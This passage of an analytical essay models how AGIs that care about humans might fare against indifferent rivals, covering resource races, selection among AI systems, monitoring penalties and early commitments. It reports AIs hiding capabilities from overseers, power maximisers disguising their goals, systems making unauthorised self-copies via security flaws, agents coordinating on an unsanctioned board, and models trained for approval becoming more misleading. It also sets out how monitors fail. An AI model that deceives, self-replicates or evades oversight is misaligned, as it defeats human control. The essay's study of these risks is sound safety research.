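| 10% | 5% | 0.04% |

An AGI that gives up only the sunlight reaching Earth loses almost nothing, even over the whole competition. One that gives up 1 per cent of its growth ends at about 46 per cent of its rival's size, and one that gives up 10 per cent ends at a negligible fraction of it.

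The lower rows assume that humans' share grows as fast as the AGI does, so that 1 per cent eventually means tens of millions of galaxies. Humans could live well on much less. Suppose instead that the AGI leaves them a fixed amount of power, *E*, and grows in proportion to the rest. If it starts with power *P*, the part it keeps is *P* − *E*, and this part doubles as often as the rival does. Its final size relative to the rival is therefore close to

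1 − *E*/*P*.

If an AGI gives humans 1 per cent of its power at the start and never increases the amount, it ends up only 1 per cent smaller than its rival, however many times they double in size. If it gives them half at the start, it ends up half as large. The AGI's disadvantage therefore depends on how much of its power humans need when the race begins, which is also when a delay is most harmful.

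The calculation probably overstates the later losses. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colony takes up space. Once an AGI's probes are travelling outwards at nearly the speed of light, the size of its territory depends on how fast they travel and when they left. Giving up a little income at home no longer slows its expansion much.

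### Whether a smaller AGI can hold what it has

An AGI 46 per cent the size of its rival could still keep humans safe if it can hold its own territory. The calculation assumes that it can, and that no conflict lets the winner take everything. If a larger AGI can seize what a smaller one has, falling behind could be fatal for the humans the smaller one protects.

The distance between stars favours the defender. In a 2025 discussion of these questions, one reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, but conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge quickly enough. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* is more pessimistic, arguing from evolutionary biology and international relations that settling space could make human annihilation more likely.

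Holdings are less secure within the solar system, where humans live. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that an AGI can shade a rival's solar collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The rival can respond by building closer still, until the collectors overheat or melt. An early builder might also disguise its project as asteroid mining for years. An AGI that cares for humans could join this race, but Earth has to stay where it is. The AGI would need an agreement with every AGI that could build closer to the Sun, or the strength to stop them, to protect Earth's sunlight.

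### Waste that an agreement could prevent

Some of the losses from competition fall on every AGI, including the resources burned in a race to colonize the universe. Wei Dai and Greenblatt disagreed about the size of this loss in a discussion under Dai's post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* (2026). Greenblatt guessed that a tiny fraction of the universe's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would bring little benefit. Dai thought that competitors could still gain by burning more, if not for speed, then for extra colony ships and warships.

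Greenblatt's point about speed is easy to check. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99 per cent, and makes it less than 1 per cent faster. But on a journey of 10 million light years, the faster probe arrives about 90,000 years earlier. If the first arrival gets the whole galaxy, an AGI might well spend the extra energy.

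Dai offers a simple model of such a contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by spending what they have. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If one spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each player's best choice is to spend a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. They divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing, they would still have divided it equally and finished with nearly one galaxy each.

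The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, speaking in July 2025, treated this kind of waste as the easier problem and gave arms races as another example. All the competitors would prefer less waste, so none has a reason to oppose an agreement that everyone can trust. He hopes better technology will make such agreements easier to enforce. The delay from sparing humans is a similar loss, since an agreement to share the delay would remove most of the harm.

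### Power maximisers

An agreement is much harder to reach with a power maximiser, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith considers such agents the most worrying exception to the strategy-stealing assumption. Unlike a power maximiser, an AGI that wants paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, because it could have made paperclips from the first.

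Dai's model can be changed so that the second player cares only about winning new territory and spends its entire half-galaxy on doing so. The first player's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then wins 29 per cent of the new galaxy and finishes with about 0.59 of a galaxy in total, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. It could match the second player's spending and win half the new galaxy, but it would then have nothing left at home for humans.

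Even here, a deal may be possible. A power maximiser that wants only territory would gain by accepting three quarters of the second galaxy in exchange for not racing. The caring AGI would finish with 0.75 instead of 0.59. But a power maximiser that values expansion or burning resources for its own sake would refuse, and so would one that expected to break the agreement later and take the rest. A caring AGI would also have to keep up with any power maximiser that was arming against it, even if it would rather use the resources for something else.

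Nobody knows whether AGIs like this will exist. Greenblatt thinks extreme cases are fairly unlikely. Carlsmith acknowledges that his search for exceptions is a little unfair, since he can pick the most troublesome of all possible values. But he suspects that competition could gradually push AGIs in this direction by rewarding those that come to value power for itself.

### Weaknesses that come from caring about humans

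Carlsmith lists other ways good values might disadvantage an agent. Not all of them apply to an AGI that cares only about preserving humans.

An AGI can preserve humans without being good in general. It could deceive other AGIs and steal their designs without harming anyone human. It would have to give up only tactics that endanger humans, such as overheating Earth to build factories faster or fighting a war with engineered diseases. An AGI with broader morals would have to give up more. It might refuse to lie, steal or exploit others, and lose to rivals that do all three.

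Human frailty is a more direct problem. A rival that cannot defeat a caring AGI could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. The caring AGI can't make an equivalent threat against an AGI that values nothing so fragile. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be just as vulnerable. He also thinks that storing humans and reviving them later would work as a last resort, although most people would hate it. Shelters and guards would be better for people, but the AGI would have to use resources on them that its rivals would put into growth.

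Threats work because a caring AGI has more to lose. In an example from Christiano, agents with one set of values control 99 per cent of the world and agents with another control 1 per cent. The minority might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would be threatening its own holdings.

Dai shows that an agent can lose a contest because it is cautious, even if nobody carries out a threat. In Dai's game, A and B compete and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A, the more tolerant agent, values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

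A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B would press, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 1.5 from passing. A therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing, and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders.

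Whether an AGI that cares about humans, A, surrenders to a rival, B, depends on what B would do with them. If B would leave people alive but in poor conditions, and A still values this outcome at 2, A surrenders and humans live in those conditions. If B would kill everyone, A might value B's victory at 0 and would press the button, giving humans a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 40 per cent chance of dying in the disaster. A ruthless rival could therefore gain by offering humans just enough to make surrender acceptable to A.

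Guarding against value drift could also take more resources than supporting humans does. An AGI that wants humans to survive for a million years has to make sure that its copies and successors want this too. A rival that does not mind what its successors value can skip these checks. If the checks slowed the caring AGI's growth by 1 per cent, it would be less than half its rival's size after 113 doublings, even if humans used almost no resources. However, most AGIs with lasting goals would need similar checks, including one that wanted to make paperclips.

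Persuasion is a danger mainly to AGIs that try to do what humans want. Without harming the people such an AGI serves, a rival might persuade them to hand over their land or ask the AGI to disarm. Christiano suggests that people could avoid this by talking to others only in controlled settings, but he doubts that they would accept such isolation. An AGI that simply kept humans alive and healthy, whatever they said, would be harder to attack in this way, but it would also ignore them when they had good reason to object.

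### Keeping power maximisers from arising

Competitors can restrain a rival instead of copying it. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Carlsmith similarly argues that if some kind of agent, such as a power maximiser, would win an open competition and ruin the future, others must prevent anyone from creating it or keep it from growing too strong. They might ban the creation of such agents, or limit space settlement, reproduction, military power and even technological progress.

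Such limits would have to cover everyone who could launch a probe. Hanson argues that once enough colonists with different goals are moving outwards quickly, nobody behind them can control them. A single power maximiser that escaped could then spread freely. The authorities would also need to recognise power maximisers before they grew strong, but a clever one would have a strong incentive to pretend to want something else.

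Carlsmith finds the remedy frightening as well as difficult. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who argue for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get a totalitarian one, or a monopoly that suppresses every newcomer and stops all learning and experiment. A civilisation that has limited its own growth could also lose to aliens that have not, though Carlsmith guesses that probably none are close enough to matter.

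He also asks whether a world of power maximisers would be as bad as it sounds. They would still need to be intelligent and inventive, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Such a world might contain knowledge, variety and some kinds of cooperation. He still thinks the risk is serious enough to justify some limits on competition. The outcome is more clearly bad for humans, because none of those possible benefits requires keeping people alive, and a power maximiser that no longer needed them would have a use for their land.

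Stopping power maximisers could still leave humans worse off. AGIs strong enough to stop every power maximiser would also be strong enough to control humans, and might restrict humans for the same reasons. For example, they might forbid people to build new AIs or settle other planets, since either could start another race. If the AGIs merged into one authority to enforce the limits, humans would also lose any protection they had gained from rivalry among the AGIs.

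## How selection among AI systems acts on care for humans

If AGIs that care about humans fall behind their rivals, they make up a smaller share of the population. Over many rounds of copying, alteration and replacement, they can become rare even if no individual AGI comes to care less.

Suppose an AGI runs power stations and spends its profits on hardware for more copies of itself. Each copy leaves some river water for the villages downstream. Adjustments to the software keep producing slightly different versions, and one of them happens to lack this habit. It uses the extra water for cooling, earns a little more, and buys hardware for more copies. Versions that earn less lose their hardware to those that earn more, even if no copy dislikes the villagers or wants to spread. If one copy in a thousand lacks the habit at first, and such copies multiply 2 per cent faster each round, they make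 up half of the population after about 350 rounds. That takes about 350 years if a round lasts a year, but less than seven years if it lasts a week.

Hendrycks (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection occurs whenever the members of a population differ, pass on their traits, and survive or multiply at different rates because of those traits. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. In one of his examples, most companies tell their AIs not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. That company's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the altruistic ones. This could happen quickly, because AIs might go through many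 generations in a few minutes.

Altruism survives in nature mostly because animals help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would make advanced AIs altruistic towards humans. An AGI's closest relatives are its own copies, and humans with nothing to offer cannot return a favour.

The speed of selection depends on how much an AGI gives up by caring about humans. If it gives up only Earth's share of sunlight, one part in 2.2 billion, uncaring AGIs would need about 15 billion rounds of selection to grow from one in a thousand to half of the population, or 42 million years at one round a day. AGIs would run out of room to grow long before then, since only about 120 doublings are possible, but selection could continue as they replaced one another on the same resources. Selection would be much faster in the early years, when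 humans need a larger share of resources. If an AGI gains more than it gives up by caring, selection makes caring AGIs more common.

### Breeding and natural selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems may meet Hendrycks's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Domestic dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from having puppies, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Today's AIs are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw, instead of leaving models such as GPT-4 to compete and produce successors on their own.

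Competition among companies does not have to reward dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. If customers and regulators were as hard on AI systems that neglected people, those systems would be at a disadvantage. But Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AIs to be lethal, much as people have bred some dogs to fight.

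In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They are less confident that breeders can keep control. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions, a developer who tests 10,000 decisions has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. The same AI would fail about a thousand times in a billion decisions.

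Developers also select AIs for intelligence, which may make them harder to control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out. Breeding cows to give more milk, by contrast, does not make them better at escaping from the farm.

Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), thinks AI is further from escaping its breeders than Müller and colleagues suggest. They reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone explicitly telling them to, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but it would let evolution begin without human control. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), object that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurable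 thresholds for it.

### When customers do the selecting

Customers cannot always tell when an AI misleads them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained to win an audience's approval. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitch. They did the same with election statements and with social media posts about the news. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

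The table gives results for the second version. An untrained model would win half the contests against itself. The last two columns show how often another AI judged that a message misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
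| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's pitch, choosing it in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

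The increases were mostly small, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate even as they won more contests. Qwen became more misleading in sales but gained almost nothing, so the pursuit of approval may not explain the whole effect. Still, the experiment counts against the hope that customers' choices will produce good AIs, because the models often became less truthful even though the audience chose every winner.

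The experiment cannot show whether AGIs would stop preserving humans. The models gave up no resources to help anyone, and nothing penalised them for misleading people. El and Zou also trained individual models instead of letting a population of them compete for hardware.

### When nobody is the breeder

Once humans can no longer stop AGIs, they also can't control which AGIs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs competing freely for many generations would be very dangerous. But they doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their successors to blind evolution when they could design them deliberately.

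A single AGI could plausibly preserve care for humans among its copies, since it can inspect them, delete any that have stopped caring about humans, and restore a version that still does. However, each AGI controls only its own copies, so natural selection still acts between AGIs. If one designs its successors to protect humans and another designs its successors to grow as fast as possible, neither decides which line ends up with more resources.

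Planning ahead could either protect care for humans or remove it sooner. An AGI that cares about humans can foresee that it will lose ground and look for allies before it does. An indifferent AGI can remove any remaining habit of helping humans in a single redesign, without waiting for a random change to do so.

### How large the penalty must be

Mohseni's model shows what it takes to stop uncaring AGIs from spreading. Suppose a caring variant leaves humans a share *x* of its resources and keeps 1 − *x*. An uncaring variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect it with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − *σq*. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring variant therefore spreads if

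1 − *σq* > 1 − *x*,

which means *σq* < *x*. As Mohseni puts it, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that caring variants leave to humans.

If caring AGIs leave humans 1 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch one in ten of the AGIs that don't and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 5 per cent. This exceeds the 1 per cent an AGI keeps by not caring, so caring AGIs keep their share. If monitors catch only one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 0.5 per cent and uncaring AGIs spread.

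The condition changes if the monitors are themselves AGIs from the same population, because uncaring AGIs do not report one another. Let *z* be the fraction of the population that does not care about humans, and let *q*₀ be the chance of detection when every AGI cares. The chance of detection is then *q*₀(1 − *z*), and the expected penalty falls as uncaring AGIs become more common. It equals the cost of caring when

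*σq*₀(1 − *z*) = *x*,

or

*z* = 1 − *x* / (*σq*₀).

This value of *z* is a tipping point. If fewer AGIs than this are uncaring, they die out. If more are, they take over.

| Share caring AGIs leave to humans | Expected penalty when all AGIs monitor | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 98% uncaring |
| 1% | 5% | 80% uncaring |
| 4% | 5% | 20% uncaring |
| 6% | 5% | None, because uncaring AGIs always spread |

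The same monitors can therefore protect a small share for humans much more securely than a large one. If caring AGIs leave humans 1 per cent, the population can recover even after three quarters of it has stopped caring, but if they leave 4 per cent, it cannot recover once more than 20 per cent has stopped. Many AGIs may also change together. If a quarter of the population runs on one model, a single faulty update could push it past a 20 per cent tipping point in a day.

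Monitors may also be less effective than one would expect from their number. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied cooperative teams of individually aligned language-model agents. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than single agents, largely because responsibility was spread across the team, so agents checked less and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

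If ten monitors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of catching an offender, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. If each relies on the others and its own chance drops to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls below 10 per cent. However, the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* worked together on shared tasks, whereas competing AGIs might refuse to accept one of their own as head of safety. The experiment also had no agents that could spread by neglecting people, so it is evidence about how well AGIs might monitor one another but not about whether they would want to.

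In Mohseni's equations, monitoring uses no resources. If it takes 0.1 per cent of an AGI's resources, an AGI that cares about humans but leaves the monitoring to others will grow slightly faster than one that also monitors. Monitors then become rarer, and eventually too few remain to stop uncaring AGIs. Letting monitors keep what they confiscate would reward them, but only while there are offenders to catch.

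Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that detection does not weaken as uncaring AGIs spread. Once AGIs are far more capable than humans, the monitors would probably have to be AIs too. They would need an income that did not depend on how much they kept for themselves, such as a fixed levy on every AGI, but the AGIs they watched would then have a reason to abolish it.

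Detection may also become harder as AI improves. Mohseni argues that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities whether or not it cares about humans. In one computed example, AGIs that care enough to monitor others initially make up 80 per cent of the population, and an offender loses half of its resources if caught. With that many monitors, the expected penalty is about 33 per cent at the start. It falls to about 3 per cent when AI is 100 times as capable, and to less than 0.4 per cent at 1,000 times.

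The example follows AI from heavy dependence on humans to complete independence. If the mix of AGIs never changes, average human welfare drops below its pre-AI level 75 per cent of the way along this path. With slow selection this happens at 68 per cent, and with fast selection at 29 per cent. Mohseni chose the numbers for illustration, so the order of these results matters more than the exact percentages.

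### How competition can produce cooperation

Selection does not always favour selfishness. Humans evolved under fierce competition for food and mates, yet they are often affectionate, loyal and fair. People who cooperate can defeat stronger individuals who fight alone, so traits that hold a group together tend to spread. One such trait is anger at cheats, which deters cheating. Ideas such as honesty, duty and justice help much larger groups to cooperate, and each generation teaches them to the next. A population of competing AGIs might develop recognisable versions of the same values.

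Fierce competition can also leave many types surviving, rather than a single ruthless one. Plankton compete for sunlight in much the same water, yet they remain very diverse. When one type becomes common, others gain by exploiting or resisting it. Similarly, an AGI that lived by robbing others might do well at first, but its success would give the others a strong reason to build defences and unite against it.

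This kind of cooperation requires that the agents have roughly equal power, or at least that none be able to defeat all the others together. They must be able to gain from working together, deal with one another repeatedly, and remember who cheated. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every possible theft. An agent would have less use for the rule if it could reliably identify the few thefts it would get away with.

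AGIs might meet some of these conditions better than humans do. They could live indefinitely, keep perfect records of one another's conduct, and perhaps inspect one another's code. But some could become much more powerful than others, and they might be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them.

Today's AI agents do not cooperate especially well, even when they are not enemies. *Worse Together* (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent. The agents had to complete jobs of varying importance overnight, using a shared budget too small to cover every job. With 8 or 16 researchers, the teams completed work worth less than what a single agent completed when acting for everyone. Agents built on some models tried to be fair, while agents built on others interfered with their peers. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped, except in the largest teams. The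 result suggests that several AGIs could deplete a shared resource that humans need without any of them intending to. But every researcher in the experiment had an agent working for them, and humans among AGIs might not.

Similar agents can also fail to coordinate because they all respond to the same information in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose between services with limited capacity. Across five models, groups that shared a record of past successes left some capacity unused. Including a different number in each agent's input reduced the unused capacity. If copies of one AGI were responsible for protecting humans, they might likewise all attend to one danger and neglect another. The experiment tested only how agents divide up a task, so it doesn't show whether they would protect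 anyone.

Agents can also cooperate against human wishes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days on an unsanctioned message board during the July hack of Hugging Face.

### Whether the rules would cover humans

Values that develop among equals would not automatically protect humans, who could do little to retaliate against a cheat or damage its reputation.

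People often extend their kindness beyond those who can repay it. They rescue injured birds and send money to strangers abroad. One likely reason is that human sympathy is fairly crude. It helped people care for their families and allies, but it also responds to other creatures in distress, and occasionally rescuing a bird does too little harm to a person's survival and reproduction for selection to remove the response. AGIs might be kind to humans for a similar reason. Those that learn from human writing would also begin with values that cover humans.

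An AGI's kindness toward humans is most secure when the AGI follows general rules without looking for exceptions. A very capable AGI could easily exempt human-owned property from its rule against theft, but other AGIs might then trust it less.

Suppose an AGI gets a tenth of its income from trade with other AGIs, and making the exception would cause a fraction *p* of them to stop trusting it. It loses 0.1*p* of its income and gains *c*, the share it would otherwise leave to humans. Following the rule without the exception is at least as good if

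0.1*p* ≥ *c*.

If humans need only Earth's share of sunlight, the AGI would keep the general rule even if making the exception meant losing only one in 220 million trading partners. If humans need 1 per cent of the AGI's resources, it would keep the rule only if making the exception meant losing at least a tenth of its partners.

Other AGIs might not object, since an exception that covers only humans would never apply to them. Reputation would then not protect humans, and any AGI that kept leaving them a share would be at a disadvantage unless something else rewarded it.

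## Which commitments must be made early

If AGIs can profit by excluding humans from their rules, humans need a promise that the AGIs can't later break. Such a promise is hard to get from anyone whose power is growing. Suppose an inventor shares a design with a manufacturer in return for a 10 per cent royalty. The manufacturer needs the inventor's help for two years, until its own engineers understand the design. It can then offer 1 per cent and dare the inventor to sue. An inventor who expects this may refuse to share the design, even though both sides would have made money at 10 per cent.

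This is the commitment problem, which can also lead humans and AIs into a war that neither wants. Mohseni takes it from Fearon's (1995) and Powell's (2006) work on the causes of war, in which a declining state may strike early because it expects its rival to demand more later. Humans who expect a stronger AI next year might start a fight for the same reason, but they could also stop building it.

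### Why humans might halt development that could benefit them

Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, humans and an AI have an agreement, and humans can still halt the development of more capable, independent AI. If they halt it, the agreement stays as it is. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again in the second period, when the AI may need humans less and have more bargaining power.

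Suppose human welfare is now 0.70 on Mohseni's scale, a little above the pre-AI baseline of 0.63, and the AI produces 6 units of whatever it wants. If development continues, the AI will no longer need humans and could produce 100 units if it had all resources. Humans will also be able to use resources 10 times as productively as before AI, so they could match their present welfare with about 12 per cent of all resources. If bargaining failed, human welfare would fall to half the pre-AI baseline.

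| Outcome | Human welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Humans halt development | 0.70 | 6 |
| Development continues without a binding promise | 0.32 | 100 |
| Development continues and the AI must leave humans 15% of resources | 0.78 | 85 |

Both sides prefer the last outcome to a halt. But an AI that doesn't care about humans would gain 15 units by breaking an ordinary promise, and nothing would stop it. Humans foresee this, so they halt development, and the AI gets 6 units instead of 85.

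If the AI cared enough about human welfare, the promise would be unnecessary. In this example, humans could safely continue development if the AI gave their welfare a weight of at least 0.97. This is slightly more than the weight needed to restore their pre-AI welfare, because humans who halt development remain better off than they were before AI. A moderate amount of care can even make a halt more likely, because if it improves the terms humans have now, they have more to lose by continuing. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, humans halt wastefully in most of the possible second periods when the AI has no care for them, in more of them when it has moderate care, and in none once its care is nearly complete.

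An AI with its own goals might therefore want humans to be able to bind it to its promises, but it is much harder to say how they could. The commitment would have to remain enforceable against an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the AI that makes a promise is unlikely to be the one that has to keep it. If many AGIs compete, a promise from one would not stop its rivals from taking the 15 per cent, so humans would need the AGIs to bind one another.

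### Two AGIs that both care a little

Imagine two AGIs of equal size, A and B, that each double their output every month. Heavy industry is about to overheat Earth, and moving people to safety would take a month's pause. Either AGI could overheat Earth alone, so people survive only if both wait. Each AGI cares about its share of all resources and also gets a bonus *v* if people survive. Here *v* is one millionth, so each would give up a millionth of all resources to save everyone.

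If one AGI races while the other waits, the one that waits ends the month with a third of their combined output and keeps that share from then on.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Each gets 0.500001 | A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.67 |
| A races | A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33 | Each gets 0.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and everyone dies, although each would have preferred that they both wait. Even if A knew that B would wait, A would also wait only if it valued saving people at least as much as a sixth of all resources.

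If A and B both wait a month, only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe passes out of reach, and each AGI loses half of that. If they can bind each other to wait, they will do so as long as *v* is above about 8 × 10⁻¹². The agreement reduces the care they need by a factor of about 20 billion. Slight care may therefore be enough to make them wait, but only if they can bind each other.

The agreement has to be conditional, because neither AGI will wait unless the other does, and each must be able to check. Suppose A would keep its side but thinks there is a probability *e* that B will secretly race for the whole month. A prefers signing to racing only if

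(1 − *e*)*v* ≥ *e* / 6.

If AGIs care so little about humans that *v* is one in a million, *e* must be below about six in a million, so they can't rely on each other's word.

Frequent inspection reduces the gain from cheating. If A and B checked each other's factories every day, and each could restart its own as soon as it found a breach, a cheat would gain only a day's lead. That is worth about 0.6 per cent of their combined resources, compared with 17 per cent for a month's lead. Each could also put up a deposit worth 1 per cent, perhaps a power station inside the other's territory, and lose it if caught. A cheat would then end up worse off, even if it didn't care about humans.

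An AGI that was indifferent to humans might also sign, because it would lose so little by waiting that the other AGI could easily compensate it. A power maximiser that valued speed for its own sake would not sign, nor would a very impatient AGI unless it cared far more about people.

The example also makes the AGIs' problem easier by including only two of them. With ten, each would have nine others to inspect, and one hidden factory could be enough to undermine the agreement. They would need a way to inspect each other before the race began, because an AGI that was already winning would have less reason to let inspectors in.

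### Commitments that cannot wait

A commitment is urgent if delay would make it impossible or far harder to obtain. The clearest case is a commitment to spare the people now alive. AGIs could restart humanity later from a genetic record, but that would not bring back anyone who had died. AGIs therefore have to make this commitment before they begin a race in which living people would be in the way.

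The deadline for protecting Earth depends on how fast industry grows. Energy use can double about six times from today's level before waste heat becomes a serious danger. AGIs would have about six years to agree on a limit if energy use doubled every year, and about six months if it doubled every month. A limit agreed later could still let the planet cool, but the people and most of the wildlife might already be dead. Once most industry is in space, AGIs need to give up much less to keep Earth habitable.

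The first powerful AGIs also need to care somewhat about humans from the start. Developers can still influence what an AI values by changing how they train it. Once AGIs design their own successors, they are likely to pass on the goals they already have, and humans will have no way to correct a mistake. The two-AGI game gives some reason to think that even a little care could do much to protect humans, but only if it is there at the start. If *v* is zero for both AGIs, they have no reason to agree to save anyone.

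Independent monitoring must begin before AGIs have anything to hide. An arms inspector who starts with a complete list of a country's factories can look for new ones, but one who arrives ten years later may never learn how many there were. A register of chips and power stations would help people inspect AGIs in the same way, and they could compile it now. Later, they would need the AGIs' consent, and any AGI that had already hidden something would have a reason to refuse.

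Humans also need title to a share of the resources that AGIs will collect later, even if they don't yet know how they want to use it. A rule that reserves a thousandth of Mercury for humans takes nothing from any particular AGI if it is adopted before anyone has claimed the planet, but once an AGI has covered Mercury with factories, the rule would take property from an owner who can fight back.

Christiano gives a related reason to settle such terms early. Two competitors who don't know which of them will win would both like a promise that the winner will treat the loser well. Once they know, the winner has no reason to make one. If they can't agree on details in time, they could agree not to find out who is winning until they have finished negotiating, or to divide everything later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to before they knew who would win. This argument is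 weaker for humans than for AGIs, because an AGI that is confident it will never be in humans' position can promise to look after the other AGIs and leave humans out, so humans have to obtain their share while they can still withhold something.

### Decisions that can wait

Nobody has to decide now how to use distant galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe would take at least 2.5 million years to get there. It could carry instructions to build nothing permanent until it received a decision. Even if everyone delayed launching probes for a century to think, they would lose only about one part in 55 million of the reachable universe. In a race, it may still be urgent to launch the probes and settle who owns whatever they reach.

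Most questions of value can wait as well. People disagree about what makes a life good, how large a population should be and how far anyone should alter human minds. An answer forced through in a year would probably preserve today's mistakes. People can keep debating these questions if they stay alive and keep their share of resources.

Some questions of value can't be put off, because the early commitments depend on them. If AGIs offered to scan everyone and then demolish the cities, humans would need to know at once whether a scan counts as survival. Where people can't agree, it is safer to choose the option that keeps the others open. Living people can be scanned later if they want it, but a scan can't restore the original body once it has been destroyed. Humans would also have to settle who is entitled to the human share, and whether AIs have moral claims that the agreement should respect.

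### Letting AIs hold resources in the meantime

Christiano has described how people could take their time over such questions while competition continues, which he calls decoupling deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob want different things. They could stop competing until they had worked out their disagreements, but that would mean giving up economic development as well as fighting, since growth can also leave one of them stronger. Instead, each could have an AI that earned money, built defences and kept them safe. When Alice and Bob had decided what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the accumulated resources.

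A child's trust fund works in much the same way. The trustees invest the money, and the child decides how to spend it after growing up. For this to work among AGIs, the trustees must keep pace with their rivals and then actually hand over control. An AGI that values humans at only a millionth of all resources will not hold everything it has in trust for them. Either that AGI must be much better aligned, or other AGIs must enforce humans' ownership of a smaller share. Christiano was writing about AIs that do what their users want. He warns that with misaligned AI, people would have to empower systems that then competed against them.

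Persuasion is one serious difficulty. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to learn from each other, but each can also mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. That gives both a reason to become cleverer quickly, so they end up competing in the discussion they meant to protect from competition. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but one of them might turn hostile before they met again. They could also agree early on not to race ahead or manipulate each other. Christiano doesn't think any of these solutions is clean, and he doubts that people can completely separate deliberation from competition.

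The other objection is that people protected from competition may stagnate. At present, a community that reasons badly tends to lose ground to others with more accurate beliefs. If an AI guaranteed that community a share of resources whatever it believed, it could keep making the same errors and eventually use a galaxy for something nobody likes. Given enough time, someone careless might build a misaligned AI. Christiano finds this frightening, even though he favours decoupling on balance. He suggests allowing safe kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live, and restricting what people can do until they have shown they are competent.

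Persuasion is a greater danger to human preservation than stagnation. A stagnant community may waste its inheritance but can recover as long as it survives, while people whom an AGI talked into giving up their title would have nothing left to recover with. Humans could guard against this by making the title impossible to sell for a fixed period, say a thousand years, but then they couldn't sell it even when they had a good reason.

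### The limits proposed in 2026

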